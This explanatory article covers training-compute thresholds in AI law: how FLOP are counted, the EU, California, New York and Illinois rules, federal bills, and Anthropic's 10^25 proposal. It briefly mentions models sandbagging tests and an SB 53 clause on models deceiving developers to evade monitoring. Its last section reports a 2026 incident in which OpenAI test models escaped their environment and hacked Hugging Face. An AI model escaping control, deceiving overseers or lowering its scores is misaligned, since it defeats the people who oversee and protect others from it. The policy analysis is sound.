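# Training-compute thresholds in AI law when models become more efficient or keep learning

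## What training-compute thresholds are and which laws use them

A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model above which a law gives the developer extra duties. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Above the threshold, the developer usually has to assess the model for dangerous abilities, publish some account of its safety measures and report serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set it at 10^26, ten times higher, as does a bill before the US Congress.

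Lawmakers adopted compute thresholds to regulate the few models that might help someone make a biological weapon, or might carry out a large cyberattack without human supervision, while leaving other developers alone. Dangerous abilities are hard to define in a statute, and nobody can test for them before the model exists. The size of a training run is easier to use because the developer plans it, pays for it and can calculate it afterwards. It is also somewhat related to danger, since models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Better algorithms weaken that relationship by getting more ability out of each operation, and so do systems that keep gaining ability after release. Much of the dispute over the thresholds is about how much this matters.

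### How developers train a model and count the work

Developers build a large language model in stages. The first, pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts the next token, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions or handles a specialized field. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A program can do the scoring when the answer can be checked automatically, such as by running tests on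 computer code.

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, while computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^19 FLOP/s reaches 10^25 operations in under twelve days and 10^26 in about 116. The American laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the count by training in whole-number arithmetic.

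For pre-training, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) that are active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the weight takes about 4 more. N includes only active weights because many models send each token through only part of their weights, and the idle ones add nothing to the count.

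A model with 10^11 (a hundred billion) active parameters, trained on 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens, uses about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, which is below the European threshold. If the developer doubles the training text to 2 × 10^13 tokens, the total rises to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. To pass the American threshold with that much text, the model would need more than 800 billion active parameters. Since the developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training begins, it knows roughly what the total will be.

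Reinforcement learning fits the formula less well. The model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, which takes about 2N operations per token whether or not an attempt changes any weights. Abandoned test runs and the computation used to generate artificial training data with another model are also hard to account for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* found no agreed standard for what to include. It reports that published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier tests and later improvements.

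The gap was modest when the stages after pre-training used little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes them as far less compute-intensive than pre-training, which was a fair description of 2023 models. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so a law's wording on the later stages now has more effect on which models it covers.

### The laws and their lines

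The American measures all use a threshold of 10^26 operations for general-purpose models. They differ in what else they require of a model and in which developers have the heavier duties.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Line (operations) | What counts | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | 10^25 | All work meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | A presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can rebut; evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
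| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training operations, with no list of stages | Reports to the federal government on training, safety tests and protective measures |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework above $500 million revenue |
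| New York RAISE Act, first version | Replaced March 2026 | 10^26 and over $100 million in compute cost, or distillation from a frontier model | Training operations and their cost | Safety duties for developers above set levels of compute spending |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10^26 | As in California | Close to California's duties, with faster incident reports |
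| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10^26 | As in California | Close to California's duties, plus yearly outside audits above $500 million revenue |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | 10^26 | As in California | Federal safety duties, with a revenue test for developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, not enacted | 10^26 | Original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications | Transparency and incident reports; audits and outside verification for the biggest spenders |

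The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to help identify general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have them. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the Center for Data Innovation, explains that a developer can try to rebut this presumption by showing that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The count is cumulative and includes compute from every activity meant to enhance the model before deployment, with details set by Commission guidelines. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus. The threshold was 10^25 when the Center for Data Innovation compared the laws in late August.

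President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, was the first government measure to use a compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the order contained two complementary definitions. One covered models with dangerous capabilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire biological weapons. The other covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as genetic code, because a specialised model can be hazardous with a thousandth of the training compute.

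In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers to report their current and planned training runs, their safety measures and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get a model to behave harmfully). President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, before a final rule took effect.

California first tried to legislate with SB 1047, which also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Under its separate rule for fine-tuning, a covered model that received more than 3 × 10^25 further operations would have become a new covered model. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. On September 29, 2025, the state enacted a lighter successor, SB 53. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.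 A foundation model has broad training data, a general purpose and many possible uses, so the definition excludes narrow scientific models of any size.

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. A model that finishes pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model once later rounds have added another 10^25. A company that has begun training a model and intends to exceed the threshold is already a "frontier developer", and some of the duties apply to it from that point.

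Those duties come in two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new model, covering, for example, its intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous calendar year must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency reports, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models.

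SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not set an acceptable level of this risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage such risks.

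California's threshold is part of the definition, so a developer above it cannot contest coverage as it could under the European presumption. The Act imposes no duties for a model just below the threshold, however capable the model is. In one of the findings in AGORA's copy, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold.

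New York's law began with a different design from California's but ended up close to it. The governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and the amended one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version covered models that took both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute cost to train. It also covered any model that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, meaning that the developer had trained a cheaper model on the stronger one's outputs. Its main duties applied to developers that had spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million in total.

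The amendments broadened the law by removing the cost floor and narrowed it by removing the distillation clause. A floor of $100 million for 10^26 operations works out to one dollar per 10^18 operations. If computing had become cheaper than that, some models above 10^26 operations would have fallen outside the original law, but the amended law still covers them. A distilled model now counts only if it meets the ordinary definition, so a small and very capable copy of a frontier model can fall outside the law.

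The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, along with the $500 million tier. It is stricter in places, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and help fund that office's work. The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

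Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the timeline in Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the law uses the same 10^26 and $500 million figures and takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies it as the first US law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual compliance audits by an independent third party.

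The shared definition leaves unclear who is responsible for a frontier model after an outsider modifies it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, relieved the original developer of responsibility for a version modified by an unaffiliated person and made that person a frontier developer if the new version met the compute test. The engrossed version of the bill includes the compute definition but not those sentences.

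All three state laws were still on the books in October, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared them, but Congress may override them. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) described the draft as a way to gather comments before a formal bill. The draft kept the 10^26 compute threshold. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it also added a revenue threshold for frontier developers and a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

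The draft's part on frontier models returned on July 23 as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill again sets the threshold at 10^26 (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), though whether a federal threshold should be 10^25 is disputed. It drops the draft's revenue test for the lowest tier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that this test would have let a laboratory with plenty of capital but no sales train frontier models without any obligations under the draft.

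The bill's upper tiers depend mainly on spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A very large developer must keep a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety work continuously. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of state law the bill would override. In September, the bill was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

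### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Policymakers chose both numbers by looking at the models of the time and deciding whether to include them. Models are not known to become dangerous at either number. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes two approaches among the early proposals. The first was to set the threshold at the level of the leading existing models, as the EU did with 10^25, which covered GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, then the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. The second was to set it above every model already released, with suggestions of 10^26 or 10^27. Executive Order 14110 followed the second approach with 10^26, which the article estimates was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. No known model had reached that level.

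When the order adopted the 10^26 threshold, no model on the market had crossed it, so it applied only to future models. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model to cross it was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. California adopted the same threshold in September 2025, and New York and Illinois copied California. By then, the threshold covered models that people were already using.

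The Center for Data Innovation concludes that the definitions have no strong technical basis. That seems right if a technical basis means a measured link between 10^26 operations and some particular danger. The thresholds do have a looser rationale, which is to watch models bigger than the ones regulators already know. But a fixed threshold serves that purpose less well as training compute grows. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that compute for notable and frontier models grew by a factor of four to five a year from 2010 to May 2024. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about a year and a half. The article also reports that two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, and that more than 200 had by the time of writing.

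### Who can move the line

Compute thresholds become outdated quickly, so most of these laws provide some way to revisit them. These arrangements vary considerably, and the EU's is the most flexible. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require amending the Act itself. The Act expressly mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as grounds for a change.

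The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, with a review at least every two years, but only to raise the thresholds. The House text would require the official to consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, which is odd given that limit. Cheaper hardware lets more developers exceed the thresholds, which could be a reason to raise them. But better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower them, and only Congress could do that.

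In the states, only the legislature can change the figure. New York's new office must publish a yearly report from January 2028 that includes any changes to the law it recommends. The May amendment to the Illinois bill provided for a similar report from 2029.

California's review comes first and is the most specific. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The statute, reprinted on the department's public comment page, requires it to consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and to align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the Act's purposes. The department must also hear from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. Where possible, it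 must prefer definitions that are simple to use, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply.

These last criteria favour a count of operations over a test of what the model can do, because a developer can estimate the count before there is a model to test. But they don't require the current number, and the department could recommend a different one or a second criterion beside it. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. The state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed as of August. Any recommendation will go to the legislature, which is free to ignore it.

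## The case for keeping training compute as the first filter

Heim and Koessler, two of the main defenders of compute thresholds, call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute correlates with a model's loss (its average error in predicting text), loss with its capabilities, and capabilities with the harm it could do, but each of these links is loose. Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that regulators still have no better way to choose which general-purpose models to look at first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches much the same conclusion from a legal perspective.

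### Filters and safeguards

The argument depends on what the law requires once a model crosses the threshold. If the threshold is a filter, the developer has to notify the regulator and test the model, and whether the model needs safeguards depends on the results. A law could instead require safeguards, such as restricted access, for every model above the threshold, regardless of test results.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute only as a first filter. They argue that such a crude measure should trigger light duties that the regulator can later lift, and that burdensome or lasting duties should wait for a better measure, such as a test for dangerous capabilities. They make an exception for a few precautions, like protecting the weights from theft, that would come too late if developers waited for test results. Even then, a developer should be able to drop the precaution if the model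 turns out to be harmless.

Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds as a first filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before starting a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, although that number doesn't mark the point at which a platform becomes harmful.

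A threshold can wrongly include a harmless model (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that people differ in which error they would rather accept. If the threshold is only a filter, a false positive means that the developer has to do some paperwork and a round of tests, and the regulator has to spend time reading the results. If it triggers safeguards directly, the developer pays for unnecessary safeguards, users lose access to a harmless model, and no later step corrects the mistake.

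This difference affects where the threshold should be. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false positive and M the cost of missing a dangerous model. If the tests work, covering the model is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, for illustration, that failing to cover a dangerous model costs $1 billion. If covering a safe model costs $1 million in testing, the law should cover any model with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If covering a safe model costs $100 million in safeguards and lost business, the chance has to be above 9%. A regulator can therefore set the threshold for a filter much lower than the threshold for a rule that imposes safeguards directly.

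But a false negative does about as much harm under either design, because a model that the filter misses is never tested, however good the tests are. Such misses may already be common under the American threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

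The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as its capabilities or number of users. The American state laws have no equivalent provision.

### What compute has going for it

Training compute can be expressed as a single number, whereas data quality has no agreed unit and capability benchmarks go out of date. Heim and Koessler don't think the lack of a standard for counting compute is critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing so fast that a 50% counting error equals less than four months of growth.

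Their rule for counting compute has held up less well. They recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. *Frontier AI Auditing* now gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model now matter more.

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, so it can have security in place during training. Tests of the finished model come too late to determine whether that security is needed.

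Outsiders could also check a reported training-compute figure. Cloud companies record chip-hours for billing and can use them to estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model's architecture or training data. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing regimes so far rely on self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of verifying them. If a company trains in its own data centres, there is also no outside cloud provider for a regulator to ask.

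A compute threshold spares small developers because larger training runs cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, which keeps the burden on the industry low. This protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of operations per dollar every 2.1 years for AI chips. If that continued, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $7 million after about seven years.

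Training compute works as a first filter only because it broadly tracks capability, though people dispute how closely it still does. This link also makes the threshold harder to evade. A developer that uses less compute with the same training methods gets a weaker model, but it can lower a model's benchmark score without making the model less capable. Better methods let a developer stay below the threshold without losing capability. Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress rather than circumvention, but the regulator still misses the model.

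### Other possible first tests

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Heim and Koessler rated eleven measures with that trade-off in mind. The table gives their ratings for six of the measures. These ratings are first-pass judgements, not experimental results. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upwards for improvements in algorithms since a reference date.

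| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known before training | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Parameter count | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
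| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |

Parameter count is available as early as compute, but it ignores how much text the model trained on. It is also easier to manipulate. A developer can lower the count by pruning weights from a finished model, which may not make the model less capable. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token can also have a very high count without being more capable.

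The number of users roughly indicates how many people a failure would affect. But a model has no users before release, and the number is a poor measure of the risk that someone steals the model or that the model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

Benchmarks and other capability tests measure risk more directly than training compute does, so Heim and Koessler want them as the second stage. These tests are a poor first filter because they need a trained model. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a developer or the model itself may deliberately lower the scores (sandbagging).

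Loss does well in the table. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. However, pre-training loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, and neither does a count of pre-training compute.

Heim and Koessler's table does not include spending. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that a cost threshold measures the same operations in money. It also requires deciding whether to count staff and experiments. They estimate that prices fall by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a fixed sum buys twice as many operations every 2.3 years. A cost threshold therefore lets through larger and larger training runs, while better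 algorithms get more out of each operation.

Cost can still be useful as a second condition. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 eventually required both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* presents adding a cost condition as a way to keep a law from covering more and more developers as computing gets cheaper.

Training compute rates below loss, capability tests and effective compute at tracking risk, but it comes out ahead overall because it is available early, easy to check and hard to evade. The case for it is stronger if the law has to reach developers before training, when loss and capability tests are not yet available and compute looks better than parameters or spending. The case is much weaker if the regulator can wait until just before release.

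### What the defenders concede

Some dangerous models need very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes how MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, was set to find the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as deadly. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less training compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. They reasonably leave such tools partly to other regulation, but that doesn't address general-purpose models that become dangerous with little compute.

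They also concede that better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold, but do not conclude that regulators should simply lower it. Better algorithms let smaller developers build capable models, so a lower threshold would subject more of them to the law. Regulators would have a reason to raise the threshold if tests show that the models just above it are harmless, or if society becomes better at defending itself.

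Heim and Koessler say a regulator should review the threshold at least every couple of months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that Congress could let an agency change the number first and take public comments afterwards. Someone who accepts the case for using training compute could therefore still object to the American state laws, which leave any change to the legislature.

### A counting method for the EU

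The study by Erben, Heim and colleagues proposes rules for what to count, how to measure it and when to change the threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026), who considers thresholds insufficient on their own, calls the study the most technically detailed defence of the threshold regime.

The count includes all computation that directly updates the final model's weights, and any that produces training material specific to the model's current state. The second part matters for programs like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took about 10^11, so counting only weight updates would have missed over 99% of the computation. The count excludes computation used for abandoned experiments and for synthetic data that could just as well train other models. Erben and colleagues acknowledge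 that excluding this synthetic data conflicts with the AI Act, which does count it.

The developer then makes two estimates, one using the formula 6 × N × D and the other multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% of that peak for 60 days, perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. In data on 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The official figure would be their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Estimates of 9 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25 would give about 1.06 × 10^25, just above the European threshold.

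Developers could leave out smaller pieces of work that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for them. The 20% figure is meant to match the remaining measurement error, but leaving work out can only lower the count, so a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations could be counted as below 10^25. By the study's own account, later training that uses little compute can add important abilities, so the omitted work may also be what made the model dangerous.

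The developer would send the regulator an estimate of its training compute when it commits its chips to the main run, usually a few days to two weeks before the run starts, and another once training is complete. To check the figures, the regulator could compare the two estimates, seek records from cloud companies and protect whistleblowers. It could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, though this would catch both dishonest developers and honest ones with better algorithms.

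Erben and colleagues would update the threshold to target the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than a fixed level of capability. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, based on how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. They are mainly concerned about the regulator's workload. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10^25, made for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

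They rely on the Commission's power of designation to deal with dangerous models below the threshold. They also say the approach would fail if developers kept reusing the same pre-trained models and improved them with later training that used little compute, because capabilities could then advance substantially while the compute count hardly changed. In 2025, they saw no sign of this happening.

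## The case for a lower threshold

In a post on December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. This is the best evidence that the American threshold misses powerful models, because Anthropic knows its own totals, while most published figures are outsiders' estimates.

The state laws impose no duties for these models, but they still cover Anthropic. A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and one with Anthropic's revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic also voluntarily publishes safety reports on its models. If Anthropic can build a leading model with less than 10^26 operations, so can other developers, and those that never cross the threshold would have no duties under the three states' laws.

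Missing some of the strongest models would matter even for a law as light as SB 53, because much of its value lies in the information it produces. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes it as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policies to build on. If the threshold is too high, legislators will have less evidence about the models where they need it most.

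McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not say how Anthropic counts operations, so it is unclear how far the threshold would have to fall to cover the models. A small cut would be enough if they took 9 × 10^25 operations, but if they took 2 × 10^25, the threshold would have to come down almost to the European level.

The counting method could decide which side of the threshold a model is on. A hypothetical model might use 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to make synthetic training data with another model. California's wording names pre-training and reinforcement learning, which total 9 × 10^25. The European count also includes synthetic data, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

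In March 2025, Willison (2025) relayed a note from Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model, that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost $7 million. At that rate, a $30 million training run would use very roughly 4 × 10^25 operations. Later Claude models may well have been bigger, but most of the 2026 releases still stayed under 10^26.

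Some observers also worry that companies will deliberately stop training just short of 10^26 operations to avoid the law's duties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Anthropic is unlikely to do this, since it has asked for a threshold that would cover such models.

### Anthropic's proposal to start at 10^25

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall outside it. Earlier versions of the bill were less likely to miss such models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust one of the definitions by regulation.

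In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold ten times lower in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic thinks the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense.

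The size test allows Anthropic to combine a low compute threshold with heavy duties. Covered developers would have to test their models for four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), publish a risk report at least every six months, and regularly bring in an independent evaluator. Heim and Koessler wanted a measure as crude as compute to trigger only light duties. Anthropic's criteria would also cover harmless models, but only at companies that can afford to comply.

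The price is that some models drop out. The table applies three sets of rules to invented developers.

| Case | California SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with $2 billion in AI revenue, model at 5 × 10^25 | Model not covered | Covered | Presumed systemic risk |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending, model at 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk |
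| The same start-up, model at 2 × 10^26 | Basic transparency and incident reports | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk |

In the last case, Anthropic's proposal covers less than California's law does. Such a start-up is plausible, since 2 × 10^26 operations cost about $140 million at 2024 prices. Anthropic's proposal is therefore stricter than SB 53 for large companies and looser for small ones. Its criterion is "more than 10^25 training FLOP", but like McCandlish's post, it does not specify which stages of training count.

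In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic said the bill represents the proposals in its framework, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Critics then objected to the powers in the bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster, on the same scale as a catastrophic risk in SB 53. The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

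Safety advocates found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators could certify themselves instead of needing a licence. Anthropic called the passage on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The framework had said that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

The dispute shows that a lower threshold does not make a law stricter if the duties it triggers are weak. A federal law also does not have to set one threshold for every state. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Representative Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 that would set a federal floor. If the floor works as such provisions usually do, states could go further, and California could lower its own threshold whatever Congress decided.

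### What kept the Hugging Face intrusion out of SB 53

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This incident did the most to reopen SB 53, but it is weaker evidence for a lower threshold than it first appears. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no disclosure rule applied and that OpenAI revealed the event itself. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

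The state said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. "Threshold" here refers to the seriousness of the incident, not to training compute. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
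- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

An intrusion that hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage cannot qualify under the clauses on weights, catastrophic harm or loss of control, no matter how much compute went into the model. It could qualify only under the deception clause, which requires both deception of the developer and a materially increased catastrophic risk.

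So if the deception clause did not apply, the definition of an incident is enough to explain why OpenAI had nothing to report. The compute threshold may also have excluded the models, because every clause depends on the term "frontier model". The clause on catastrophic harm does so through the definition of catastrophic risk, and the others use the term directly. But OpenAI does not publish training totals for its models, so there is no public figure to compare with the threshold.

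Lowering the threshold would probably not have changed the result. Anthropic's framework has its own list of critical safety incidents, which closely follows California's. The main difference is that Anthropic's list would include theft or malicious modification of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. With Anthropic's list and a threshold of 10^25, a break-in at another company would still go unreported unless it met the deception clause.

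On August 21, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, proposed a change better suited to the case: extending the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face incident fits that definition. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. The changes that Constantin lists would not alter the 10^26 figure.

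State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said the governor should have signed the earlier bill. SB 1047 also set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, so Wiener's complaint is about the duties rather than the threshold. The bill would have required reports when a covered model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

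A wider definition would give the government information before the public, because SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law, according to the digest in LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

### California's response

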